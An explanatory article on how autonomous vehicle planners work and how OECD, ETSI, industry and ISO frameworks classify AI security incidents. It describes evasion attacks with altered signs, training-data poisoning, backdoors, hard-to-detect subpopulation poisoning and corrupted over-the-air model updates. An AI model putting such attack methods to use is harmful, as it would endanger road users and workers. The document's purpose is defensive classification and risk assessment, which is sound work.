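# What Counts as an AI Security Incident When an Autonomous Vehicle's Planning Is Corrupted by an Attack or a Machine-Learning Failure

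## How an autonomous vehicle plans its behaviour

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that can drive itself for some or all of a journey. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Within the ADS, the planning module, or planner, decides what the vehicle will do next. Several times a second it chooses a manoeuvre, such as following the car ahead or changing lane, and a trajectory, which is a timed path of positions and speeds for the next few seconds. An attacker can corrupt these choices, as can a machine-learning (ML) component that fails without being attacked. An ML component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules. The two cases can look the same to an onlooker, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the ADS produces a plan.

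The usual scale of driving automation has six levels, defined in standard J3016 by the engineering society SAE International. At level 0 a person does all the driving. At levels 1 and 2 the system assists with steering, speed or both while a person supervises. At level 3 the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A level 4 vehicle does all the driving without human help under certain conditions, and a level 5 vehicle does so without those restrictions. At levels 4 and 5 no driver stands by to overrule a bad plan. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for levels 3 to 5. An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it was designed for, such as roads, weather and speeds. A robotaxi's ODD might be mapped city streets in dry weather, which would exclude a motorway in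 snow.

### One driving cycle

Engineers have traditionally built the ADS as a pipeline of stages, each with its own task. Suppose a car on a city street comes up behind a van stopped to unload.

The cycle begins when cameras record images, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) measure distances, and a satellite receiver gives a rough position. Perception turns these measurements into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van 30 metres ahead, a cyclist on the left, a lane marking and a green light. Localisation matches sensor data against a digital map to determine the car's position and heading. Prediction forecasts where each road user tracked by perception will be over the next few seconds. The planner uses the scene description, the car's position on the map and the forecasts to work out a trajectory, which control turns into steering, throttle and brake commands.

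In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a 2021 report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Dede, Hamon and colleagues treat localisation as part of perception, while Fernández Llorca and colleagues make it a separate layer. In both schemes, planning depends on the output of the earlier stages. A modular planner receives only the description, not images, so if perception leaves out the van, the planner cannot detect it. Dede and colleagues also note that later modules amplify uncertainty from earlier ones. For example, if perception misjudges the cyclist's speed by 1 metre per second, a straight-line forecast will misplace the cyclist by 3 metres after three seconds.

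The cycle then repeats with fresh measurements. A bad trajectory from a single cycle may have no effect, because the next cycle replaces it within a fraction of a second, but an error that persists over many cycles changes the car's path.

### Inside the planner

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) divides planning into three layers. Route planning finds a way from start to destination. It treats the road network as a graph, with junctions as points and road segments as links weighted by distance or time, and searches for the shortest or fastest path. Standard algorithms do this well without ML. Behaviour planning picks the next driving action, such as following, yielding or changing lane. Dede and colleagues describe a left turn as a sequence of such actions, in which the vehicle stops before the junction, watches the oncoming and crossing traffic, checks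 for pedestrians, waits until the path is clear, and turns. Trajectory planning then sets the exact positions and speeds.

That last layer is usually an optimisation problem. The planner compares possible trajectories and takes the one with the lowest cost. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic*, use a cost function of a common form, which in simplified notation reads

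$$J(\tau) = w_s\,C_{\text{safety}}(\tau) + w_p\,C_{\text{progress}}(\tau) + w_c\,C_{\text{comfort}}(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is a candidate trajectory, each $C$ is a penalty, and the positive weights $w_s$, $w_p$ and $w_c$ set how much each penalty counts.

The safety term in Yang and colleagues' planner uses time-to-collision, which is the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives a time-to-collision of three seconds. The planner penalises a trajectory whenever time-to-collision falls below a chosen threshold. One version counts the moments below the threshold, and another gives more weight to moments further below it. The progress term, which they call efficiency, measures how much less distance the car covers than it would at its initial speed. The comfort term is the sum of squared accelerations, forwards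 and sideways. Squaring makes the penalty for harsh braking larger than for gentle braking that sheds the same speed. Braking at 4 metres per second squared for one time step adds 16 to the sum, while braking at 1 for four steps adds 4.

The planner must also respect hard limits. In Hu and colleagues' formulation, a trajectory must obey the physics of the vehicle, keep within bounds on its motion and commands, and stay inside free space, the region in which the car would hit nothing. The planner can accept a little more safety cost in exchange for progress if the weights favour that, but it cannot break a hard limit. Free space, like time-to-collision, comes from the perceived scene, so if an object is missing from that scene, the free-space limit does not prevent a trajectory that would hit it.

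### Learned parts and end-to-end planners

ML was first used in the pipeline for perception, where neural networks for recognising objects in images became standard during the 2010s. In 2021 Dede and colleagues still described its use in planning and control as in its infancy. Three years later Fernández Llorca and colleagues reported that end-to-end deep learning was becoming the predominant approach to planning. Hu and colleagues, writing at the end of 2025, describe a more cautious practice in which developers let learned methods make upper-level decisions, such as which manoeuvre to attempt, and keep conventional methods underneath as a safety layer. The two later accounts probably differ because Fernández Llorca and colleagues describe where research is heading, while Hu and colleagues describe what developers will trust on a real road.

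A planner that looks like classical mathematics, with explicit weights and limits, can also contain a learned part. Calculating the safety cost of every possible lane change takes too long for real-time driving, so Yang and colleagues train a neural network to estimate it and build that network into the optimisation. If the network underestimated the danger of a manoeuvre, the optimiser would work as designed and still pick a bad trajectory.

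In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) combine a rule-based planner with a largely learned one. The rule-based planner generates fifteen candidates, from five target speeds and three positions across the lane, and proposes the best. The other planner proposes a trajectory using a neural network trained on driving data. A shared check rejects any proposal that would lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds. A scoring function then ranks the remaining proposals, mainly on a weighted average in which time-to-collision has a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. If both proposals fail the check, the car makes an emergency stop. In simulated driving on nuPlan, a benchmark that draws on recorded traffic, each planner alone caused 25 at-fault collisions and the combination caused 16. On interPlan, a benchmark of unusual and highly interactive situations, the combination scored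 54.10 out of 100, against 44.05 for the better of its two planners. The safety layer therefore helps, but unfamiliar scenes remain hard. Because the check relies on the same perceived objects as the planners, it cannot detect an impending collision with a van that perception has missed.

End-to-end designs go further and merge the stages. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes them as single neural networks that map sensor data to driving actions or planned trajectories. They are attractive partly because they rely less on the hand-over points between modules, which another survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes as brittle. According to the 2026 survey, an end-to-end system can still have recognisable parts, but its developers organise their training around the final driving behaviour. Some newer systems include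 a world model, a learned simulator that plays candidate trajectories forward before the system commits to one. Vision-language-action models add a language model, so the same system can process camera images, reason in words about the scene and produce the car's next movements.

These designs blur the line between perception and planning, which can make a crash harder to explain. With a modular car, an engineer can check the log to see whether the van was on the list of objects that perception passed to the planner. An end-to-end network may not produce such a list, and even if developers have trained it to output one, the trajectory may not depend on that list.

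### Where a wrong movement begins

When a car with an ADS moves wrongly, the cause may be the planner, the information that reaches it, or what happens to its plan afterwards. To see the difference, consider a planner that can brake early or late for the stopped van. It ranks the two options by the weighted average of Le Large and colleagues, in which a higher score is better. Suppose, for illustration, that early braking scores 1.0 for time-to-collision, 0.8 for progress and 1.0 for comfort, while late braking scores 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. The weighted average is (7 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.8 + 2 × 1.0) / 14 = 0.93 for early braking and 0.90 for late braking, so the car brakes early.

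| Situation | Early braking | Late braking | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scene, original weights | 0.93 | 0.90 | Early |
| Van missing from the perceived scene | 0.93 | 1.00 | Late |
| Weight on time-to-collision cut from 7 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | Late |

When the van is missing from its inputs, the planner works correctly but with false information. It calculates that braking late carries no collision risk, so it chooses to brake late. When the weight is cut, the inputs are accurate but the planner itself has been altered. An intruder or a faulty software update could have changed the weight. A learned planner may have no such weight to change, but tampering with its training would have a similar effect, as would training data that contained too few stopped vans.

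Both cases produce a corrupted plan, meaning planned behaviour that differs from what the planner should have chosen in the real scene, whatever the cause. The comparison must be with the real scene because, in the missing-van case, the planner made no error given the scene it received.

A car can also execute a sound plan badly. For example, the planner may choose to brake early, but the car fails to do so because the road is icy or the brakes are worn. Some deviation from the plan is normal. *Vehicular Safety Applications and Approaches* (2022) explains that a feedback controller constantly corrects tracking errors, which arise partly because its model of the vehicle is inexact. An attacker can also interfere with execution. JRC's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022) describes how security researchers, in work they presented in 2015, took remote control of a widely sold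 car model over the internet. Someone who did that to an autonomous car and overrode only its brake commands could cause a crash without corrupting the plan.

### Integrity, availability and the path to failure

A plan can lose two properties defined in information security, integrity and availability. The standard ISO/IEC 27000 defines integrity as accuracy and completeness, which a corrupted plan has lost. Availability means being accessible and usable on demand, and a plan loses it by arriving late or not at all. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the deadlines of a vehicle's computing tasks by the consequences of missing them. Missing a hard deadline is catastrophic, missing a firm one makes the result useless, and missing a soft one has no real consequence. A trajectory around an obstacle close ahead has a hard deadline,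 so even a perfect one may be worthless if it arrives a second late. Neither property's definition mentions an attacker, which is one reason why definitions of a security incident can differ.

Dependability engineers describe a malfunction as a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause, such as a component defect or outside interference. An error is the incorrect internal state that the fault produces. A failure occurs when the error reaches the output, so the component no longer delivers the service it should. In a pipeline the chain repeats, because the failure of one stage acts as a fault for the next.

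Dede and colleagues mention an AI system that ignores a stop sign partly covered by snow. The fault might be training data with too few snowy signs. The error is a wrong classification inside the perception network, and perception fails when it passes on a scene without the sign. For the planner, that incomplete scene is an external fault. It leads to an internal picture of an open junction, and then to a trajectory that runs straight through. In an experiment at JRC, researchers put a sticker on a stop sign, and a traffic-sign recognition system classified the sign as the end of a speed limit. If a planner relied on that output, the later steps could be the same as with the snow, and only the origin would differ.

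The sticker is an example of an evasion attack, in which someone crafts an input that makes a trained model produce a wrong output without changing the model. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the finished model contains a weakness or a particular malfunction. A backdoor is a weakness of this kind that has no visible effect until the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Evasion affects one vehicle, or the vehicles that pass one spot, but poisoning can affect many more. Manufacturers retrain their models on new data and, as JRC points out, could send a corrupted model to many vehicles at once through an ordinary over-the-air update.

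## What counts as an AI security incident

A planner can produce the same trajectory whether snow covers a stop sign or an attacker puts a sticker on it. Published definitions differ on whether both cases are security incidents, and on whether an incident requires harm to someone. Comparing the definitions is easier if the driving error stays the same and only its cause and outcome change.

Suppose that an autonomous car approaches roadworks where a sign and a row of cones close the right-hand lane, and that its planner chooses a trajectory into the closed lane. The case has four versions:

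- Attacked crash: someone has altered the sign so that the car's perception misreads it, and the car injures a road worker.
- Unattacked crash: the sign is intact, but the training data contained too few lane closures, and the car injures a worker in the same way.
- Near miss: someone has altered the sign, and the car enters the lane but stops a metre short of the worker.
- Test finding: a red team, meaning people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, shows in simulation that an altered sign would send the car into the lane. No car on the road has done this.

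### AI incidents and AI hazards

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defined AI incidents and AI hazards in a 2024 paper. Both definitions appear in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a specification that the European standards body issued in March 2026 to help organisations share information about incidents. An incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

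- injury or other damage to people's health
- disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard has the same elements, except that the harm only has to be a plausible result.

Both crashes are AI incidents because each injures a worker. They count even if the planner acted as it was trained to and did not malfunction, because the harm still came from how people developed and used it. The near miss and the test finding are AI hazards. Driving into a closed lane breaks traffic law, but the third harm on the list covers only laws that protect certain rights, so the offence alone does not make a hazard an incident.

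ETSI also defines a serious incident, with reference to the European Union's AI Act, as one with an outcome such as death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. None of these terms requires an attacker, and this part of the specification does not define an AI security incident. ETSI says the preparatory work showed that people need fundamentally different information for AI safety and for AI security. A third part of the specification is to cover security records.

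### A definition with a security condition

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines "AI security incident" as part of a taxonomy for reporting such incidents, which the group has since revised several times. The group includes staff of Microsoft, Qualcomm, IBM and Germany's federal cybersecurity office. It reports that ETSI chose its proposal in late 2025 as the basis for a standard, so the definition may shape official reports.

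They keep the OECD's four harms but change the condition that precedes them. In the 2026 version, an AI security incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which "the confidentiality, integrity, or availability of an AI system is affected" and which leads to one of the harms. The definitions of the three properties come from ISO/IEC 27000. Integrity and availability have the meanings given earlier, and confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, entities or processes.

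The crash in the attack case meets both parts of the definition. The trajectory into the closed lane is a wrong output, which the taxonomy counts as an effect on integrity, and the crash hurts a worker. The near miss and the test finding do not meet the definition because they harm nobody.

Some cases could qualify even if the car drives normally. If a competitor copied the planner's model, the theft would breach confidentiality. It might also harm the developer's intellectual property rights, though Bieringer and colleagues write in a companion paper on incident reporting that companies can currently protect AI models only as business assets, not as intellectual property.

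It can also be hard to say which system has lost its integrity. The taxonomy uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Both a whole ADS and a learned planner inside it fit this definition. In the attacked crash, as with the van missing from the perceived scene, the planner may seem to have worked correctly even though the output of the whole ADS was inaccurate. The taxonomy does not cover systems made of several models or components, so it gives no rule for choosing between them. For a vehicle, the whole ADS is the better choice because its behaviour is what puts people at risk.

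Bieringer and colleagues also want to separate AI security incidents from general security incidents, but their wording only partly does so. Suppose an intruder breaks into a car through an ordinary software flaw and changes the weights in its planner's cost function. The intruder has affected the integrity of an AI system without exploiting any weakness specific to AI. The companion paper accepts that the line is blurred and gives model theft as an example. A thief can query a model many times and train a copy on the answers, or simply copy the model file, and practitioners tend to record both as a leaked model. The paper proposes that reports trace the attacker's steps and, where both AI-specific and conventional weaknesses played a part, link to the records of the conventional ones.

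### From a potential effect to an actual one

The February 2025 definition was wider, covering a system whose confidentiality, integrity or availability was "actually or potentially affected", while the 2026 version requires that it "is affected".

The change matters most for red teams. The test showed that an altered sign could corrupt the plans of a whole fleet, but none of those cars has yet planned anything wrong. The red team could argue under the 2025 wording that the fleet's integrity was potentially affected, but it cannot make that argument under the 2026 wording. Repeating the test with a real car on a closed track would actually affect that car's integrity, but the test would still fall outside the 2026 definition if it caused no harm.

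For near misses, the effect of the change depends on how far the attack got. If someone alters the sign but the car still reads it correctly, the loss of integrity was only potential, so the new wording excludes the case. The car that stops a metre from the worker did lose its integrity, because it planned and drove a wrong path. It meets the "is affected" condition, and the only condition it fails is harm.

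A sensible reason to exclude test findings is that researchers can generate altered inputs in very large numbers. The companion paper warns that AI security could one day produce more incidents than conventional cybersecurity and overload slow reporting procedures, although conventional incidents are still more common in practice. The taxonomy can still record test findings as vulnerabilities, which it keeps separate from incidents, even before anyone exploits them. One vulnerability can later be linked to many incidents, and one incident to several vulnerabilities.

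Near misses fit less well. A vulnerability record describes a weakness, not a specific event in which a car nearly hit someone. The OECD's "AI hazard" category would include that event but does not distinguish attacks from failures. Neither scheme has a separate category for an attack that corrupts a car's plan but hurts nobody.

### The vehicle industry's terms

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles, covers harmless attacks because it doesn't require harm for either a cybersecurity event or a cybersecurity incident. It defines an event as security information that proves relevant to a particular vehicle system or component, and an incident as a situation in the field that can involve the exploitation of a vulnerability.

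Under this standard, the near miss is an incident if engineers accept that a perception network's tendency to misread altered signs is a vulnerability. The test finding is an event because it is relevant information but did not arise in the field. The crash without an attack is harder to classify. A lack of training data is not an exploit, but engineers may not know on the day of the crash that it was the cause. The phrase "can involve" lets them treat the crash as a possible incident until they rule out an attack.

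| Definition | Attacked crash | Unattacked crash | Near miss | Test finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD, ETSI) | Yes | Yes | No, an AI hazard | No, an AI hazard |
| AI security incident, 2026 wording (Bieringer and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if read literally | No | No |
| Cybersecurity incident (ISO/SAE 21434) | Yes | Only while an attack remains possible | Yes | No, a cybersecurity event |

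### Whether there must be an attacker

The 2026 definition by Bieringer and colleagues does not mention an attacker. In the crash that involved no attack, the planned path was inaccurate and a worker was injured. If integrity means accuracy, the crash appears to satisfy every condition of the definition.

However, the rest of the paper suggests that an AI security incident requires an attacker. It classes autonomous vehicle accidents caused by malfunction as non-security incidents, citing San Francisco's page for reporting them as an example. It describes unethical uses of AI as fundamentally different from AI security incidents because no attacker is present. It also sets aside another group's proposal for reporting AI flaws because a flaw can be reportable without an adversary or a vulnerability.

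The taxonomy also has a field for malicious intent, meant to confirm that a case is a security incident. But one of the sample answers is "No", for a failure that involved no attack. If the field determines which cases qualify, that answer should exclude the case from the collection. But if it only describes cases, the collection can include failures without an attack, and the broad reading is correct. The paper's remarks about vehicle accidents make the first interpretation more likely, but the definition would be clearer if it stated that malicious intent is required.

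The word "affected" is weak support for the narrow interpretation, which requires an attacker. A defender could argue that nothing has affected the integrity of an untouched planner that was never good at lane closures, since it is exactly as accurate after the crash as before. This argument fits poorly with the taxonomy, which counts a wrong output as an integrity effect whether or not the model has changed. Requiring a change to the model would also exclude many evasion attacks, because an altered sign, like a shortage of training data, leaves the model untouched.

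The mismatch probably comes from combining two sources. Four co-authors developed the definitions by revising existing ones, taking the harms from the OECD and the properties from ISO/IEC 27000. The ISO properties describe what security protects, and a typing error can make information inaccurate just as sabotage can. The OECD's definition deliberately covers all causes of harm. Because neither source requires an attacker, the combined definition doesn't either.

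### How other researchers group the cases

*SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) classified 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023, drawn from four public databases. It describes AI incidents as typically resulting from either misbehaviour, in which a system departs from its intended behaviour, or misuse, in which someone uses it wrongly. Its term "AI incident" therefore covers both crashes, as the OECD's does.

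| Risk | Incidents | Misbehaviour | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 132 | 123 | 9 |
| Security only | 62 | 31 | 31 |
| Safety and security | 46 | 25 | 21 |

Of the 108 incidents with a security risk, 56 were misbehaviour. In 25 of the 62 incidents that involved security alone, someone had discovered a weakness but nobody had maliciously exploited it. One example was Apple's Face ID failing to tell nearly identical people apart. May and colleagues therefore classed many cases without an attack as security incidents, even though they describe security in general as protecting software against unauthorised parties.

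These figures support the broad definition less than they seem to, because misbehaviour and misuse do not correspond to failure and attack. May and colleagues note that adversarial attacks can cause fatal misclassifications and call the result misbehaviour, so the attacked crash could fall into that category. Their examples of misuse include delivery drivers forced onto unsafe routes by an AI navigation system, which nobody had attacked. The first author also did the labelling alone, largely from media reports, so the exact proportions deserve caution.

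The 2021 report on autonomous driving by Dede and colleagues is similar in this respect. Its subject is cybersecurity, but it includes the stop sign partly covered by snow, which involves no attacker. A study of risks can sensibly include both attacks and accidental failures, because engineers have to prepare for both. A definition of an incident also determines how people record and handle a case after it happens.

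### The case for a broad definition

Supporters of a broad definition can point out that both crashes look the same from the roadside and injure the worker in the same way. The operator also has the same urgent tasks, such as helping the worker, keeping other cars away from similar roadworks and saving the logs. Responders would lose time if they had to decide whether an attack or a failure caused the crash before acting.

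The usual answer is that "AI incident" already covers both crashes, the one caused by an attack and the one caused by a machine-learning failure, so an operator can base its emergency plan on that term. For autonomous vehicles, a broad definition of "AI security incident" would add very little. A corrupted plan is inaccurate by definition, so every harmful one would involve a loss of integrity. Nearly every AI incident that began with a bad plan would then also be an AI security incident, and an investigator would learn nothing from the word "security".

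Uncertainty about the cause better supports the broad definition. The companion paper by Bieringer and colleagues lists reasons why investigators may never find the cause of an AI failure. The same model and input may not reproduce the failure, because the model and the input preparation involve randomness. The weakness may have come from polluted or low-quality training data, from reused model weights or from code, and the data may have passed through several public sources. Even a sample that triggers the failure may not prove that anyone planted the weakness.

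The paper singles out subpopulation poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data for one narrow group of inputs, as particularly hard to distinguish from a cause unrelated to security. In the roadworks case, a planner might fail only at closures marked with one type of sign, which could result from poisoning or from a training set with very few signs of that type. If a case counted as a security incident only after someone proved an attack, the records would omit the best-hidden attacks.

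A narrow definition can partly solve this problem with a provisional label, much as ISO/SAE 21434 allows. The operator would treat the crash as a suspected security incident and update the label when the evidence came in. Some crashes will never yield that evidence, so "unknown" must be allowed as a final label. Otherwise investigators would be under pressure to guess, and wrongly guessing "failure" would hide an attack as effectively as a definition that excluded it.

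### The case for a narrow definition

The main argument for a narrow definition is that the two crashes need different remedies. After the unattacked crash, engineers can collect more examples of lane closures, retrain the model, or keep the cars away from roadworks in the meantime. After the attacked crash, someone also has to replace the sign, look for others like it, and consider that the attacker may respond to any repair by trying again with different tactics.

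The difference is smaller for ML than for conventional software, where engineers can often fix a known vulnerability completely. The companion paper explains that defences against many AI attacks are immature and that attackers often get around them. A developer may therefore respond to an altered sign by retraining on more varied signs, much as it would for a data shortage. But retraining does not catch the person who altered the sign, and if the attacker had poisoned the training data, retraining on the same data could restore the weakness.

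Disclosure also differs between attacks and failures. In conventional cybersecurity, people who find a vulnerability usually give the supplier time to fix it before publishing, so that others cannot copy the attack. An operator that learns of a failure with no attacker has more reason to warn other operators immediately, since their cars may be approaching similar roadworks. Bieringer and colleagues note that delaying publication works less well for AI, because there may be no fix to wait for. They propose that organisations share harmful inputs in batches so that others can test their own systems.

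This argument is incomplete because a failure that involved no attack can also give attackers ideas. Anyone who reads a public report that a certain arrangement of cones confuses a planner learns how to confuse it on purpose. The weakness behind such a failure is a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it, even if nobody has. Publication decisions should therefore depend on whether someone could reproduce the failure at will, which the label given to the original incident doesn't reliably show.

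Liability is the last reason to separate the cases. A person who alters a road sign may have committed a crime, while responsibility for a crash without an attack falls on the people who trained, tested and approved the planner. But an attack does not automatically clear the manufacturer, which may have neglected a known weakness. Bieringer and colleagues add that legal liability may remain unclear when nobody can establish a vulnerability's technical origin, and that organisations tend to assume security is another team's responsibility. A company might also prefer to call a failure an attack to blame an outsider, or call an attack a failure to avoid admitting that its security was weak. This is a reason to record the evidence for the cause along with the label.

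The narrow definition is more useful as long as "AI incident" still covers every harmful case and investigators can leave the cause open. It separates attacks from other failures, which matters for repairing the system and for deciding whether to search for an attacker. The narrow definition would be less useful if a law or reporting scheme covered only security incidents, because crashes not caused by an attack would then go unreported.

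### Three questions for any case

Much of the disagreement disappears if investigators establish the facts of a case before they choose a label. They need to know what caused the event, which property the system lost, and what harm followed.

The cause may be an attack, a failure without an attack, or unknown. An attack and a failure can also combine, as when a poorly trained system misreads a slightly altered sign that a well-trained one would have read correctly. If the vehicle then crashes, the record should include both the alteration and the poor training, since removing either might have prevented the crash.

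In the roadworks case, the ADS lost integrity because the plan was wrong. If the planner had produced no trajectory in time and the car had stopped in moving traffic, the ADS would have lost availability. A system can also contribute to harm without losing any of the three properties, for example if a passenger orders a working car to stop where it blocks an ambulance. Such misuse can be an AI incident, but it does not meet the security condition of Bieringer and colleagues.

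The harm depends on both the system's error and where the system is used. The companion paper compares two attacks that make a vision system confuse red and green, one on an autonomous vehicle and the other on a supermarket checkout that recognises apples. Both systems lose integrity, but the vehicle may drive through a red light, while the shop may charge the wrong price.

Each definition depends on a different set of these answers. The OECD defines an AI incident by harm and the involvement of an AI system. The 2026 wording of Bieringer and colleagues depends on the lost property and the harm, and the narrow reading also requires an attack as the cause. ISO/SAE 21434 depends mainly on whether an attack is possible. In the unattacked crash, a shortage of training data led to a loss of integrity and an injury, so the crash is an AI incident but not an AI security incident in the narrow sense.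 If investigators later found that someone had altered the sign, they would revise only the cause, and the crash would then be an AI security incident in the narrow sense too.

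## How these cases differ from conventional automotive faults

In both roadworks crashes, every part of the car was in working order. The car industry's established safety methods developed around parts that break, such as a brake-pressure sensor. In a car with electronically controlled brakes, this sensor measures brake-fluid pressure, and a controller adds pressure until the reading matches the braking the driver or the ADS has requested. If the sensor sticks at a high reading, the controller stops adding pressure too early and the car brakes weakly.

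### How ISO 26262 handles a failed sensor

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. In the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from the design intent. The stuck sensor fits this definition because its designers intended it to report the true pressure.

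The standard distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens when a physical part wears out or breaks, such as when a solder joint in a sensor cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail, but a large number of identical sensors fail at a fairly steady rate. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in design, software or production, such as software that converts every sensor reading into the wrong unit. The failure recurs whenever the same conditions do, until someone corrects the mistake.

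Engineers can calculate with random failures. Suppose the sensor fails once in 10 million hours of use, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The controller runs a diagnostic that compares the reading with a second sensor and with how sharply the car is slowing. If the diagnostic catches 99% of failures, the rate of undetected failures is

$$\lambda_{\text{undetected}} = \lambda\,(1 - c) = 10^{-7} \times (1 - 0.99) = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

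where $\lambda$ is the failure rate and $c$ is the share that the diagnostic catches. When it catches one, the car can switch to a backup and pull over. Systematic failures have no comparable rate, so ISO 26262 deals with them mainly through the way engineers work, including written requirements, reviews and tests.

How strict all this must be depends on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least strict, to D. Analysts derive it from three judgements about the hazard. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal ones). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and describes how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could hurt someone, not how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability runs from C0, where people can generally keep the situation under control, to C3, where they can hardly do so or not at all. The standard has a lookup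 table for combining the three, and if none of them is zero, adding the numbers gives the same result:

$$S + E + C = 10 \rightarrow \text{D}, \quad 9 \rightarrow \text{C}, \quad 8 \rightarrow \text{B}, \quad 7 \rightarrow \text{A}$$

At a sum of 6 or less, ordinary quality management is enough.

Weak braking in city traffic, for example, could kill a pedestrian (S3), and a car brakes in traffic on almost every journey (E4). If a person is driving, analysts might judge that most drivers would notice and press the pedal harder (C2). These ratings add up to 9, so the hazard gets ASIL C. In a robotaxi nobody is there to press the pedal, so controllability becomes C3 and the same hazard gets ASIL D.

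*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this reasoning to perception networks. It assigns C3 to a misclassification caused by a crafted input because a car at level 4 or above has no driver to fall back on. Removing the driver can raise a rating by two levels. For example, a hazard with S2, E3 and C1 adds up to 6 and needs no ASIL, but with C3 it adds up to 8, which is ASIL B. The classes leave room for judgement, so two manufacturers may rate the same hazard differently.

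An ASIL rates the hazard, not its cause. A planner that commands braking too late in the same street endangers the same pedestrians just as often, so it should also be rated ASIL D. But ISO 26262's methods for that rating may not help, because the standard excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is faulty. The next edition will probably keep this exclusion, which appears in the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. ISO lists a twelve-week ballot on that draft starting on 14 October 2026.

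### ISO 21448, for systems in which nothing has broken

The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the gap that this exclusion leaves. It deals with functional insufficiencies, which are shortfalls in specification or performance that can cause a hazard even when the system has none of the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The specification is insufficient if nobody decided what the planner should do when cones contradict the lane markings, and performance is insufficient if perception recognises cones too late in low sun. ISO's examples of causes include unexpected behaviour from a decision-making algorithm, and it notes that such causes matter particularly for ML.

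An insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, such as the low sun. Safety work is therefore largely a search for those conditions. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes how the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know them and whether they are hazardous. When engineers know that the car mishandles a certain type of lane closure, they can improve the system or keep the car away from such closures. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are much harder to deal with. Engineers look for them with long test drives and simulation, but they can't prove that none remain.

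In July 2026 ISO began studying a working draft of the next edition. Its scope explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers.

### ISO/SAE 21434, which rates attacks by their ease

The current edition of ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines incidents and has manufacturers assess the risk of attacks in advance. Breier and Hou explain in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) that analysts identify what an attacker could damage and trace the paths to that damage. They then give each path a risk value from 1 to 5, based on its impact and feasibility.

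The impact rating resembles the one in ISO 26262. Analysts rate the consequences for road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe, considering financial, operational and privacy effects as well as safety. According to *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026), the criteria come from ISO 26262, so an injured worker should count equally in both assessments.

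For attacks, analysts estimate feasibility instead of a failure rate. ISO/SAE 21434 defines attack feasibility as the ease of successfully carrying out the actions in an attack. Analysts can't measure how many times per hour someone will decide to alter a road sign, but they can estimate how hard altering it would be. One of the standard's example methods adds points for five kinds of difficulty. A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

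The table applies this scale to an altered roadworks sign, before and after a researcher publishes an alteration that works. The points come from the standard, but the levels chosen are only illustrative.

| Difficulty | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to six months: 17 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
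| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 24, low | 5, high |

A sensor's failure rate depends on how it is built and used. The feasibility of an attack also depends on what attackers know, which can change suddenly even if the car stays the same.

Feasibility ratings also vary more than failure rates. Another example method in the standard rates attacks only by where the attacker must be, and Breier and Hou show that it rates every attack needing physical access as very low, however easy the attack is. It isn't obvious how to apply this method to the altered sign, because the attacker touches the road equipment but not the car. Pavlitska and two colleagues give ratings based on their judgement rather than on measurements. They rate a misleading sticker on another vehicle as medium, because the attacker has to get close, and the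 poisoning of training images as high, because the images are easy to slip in.

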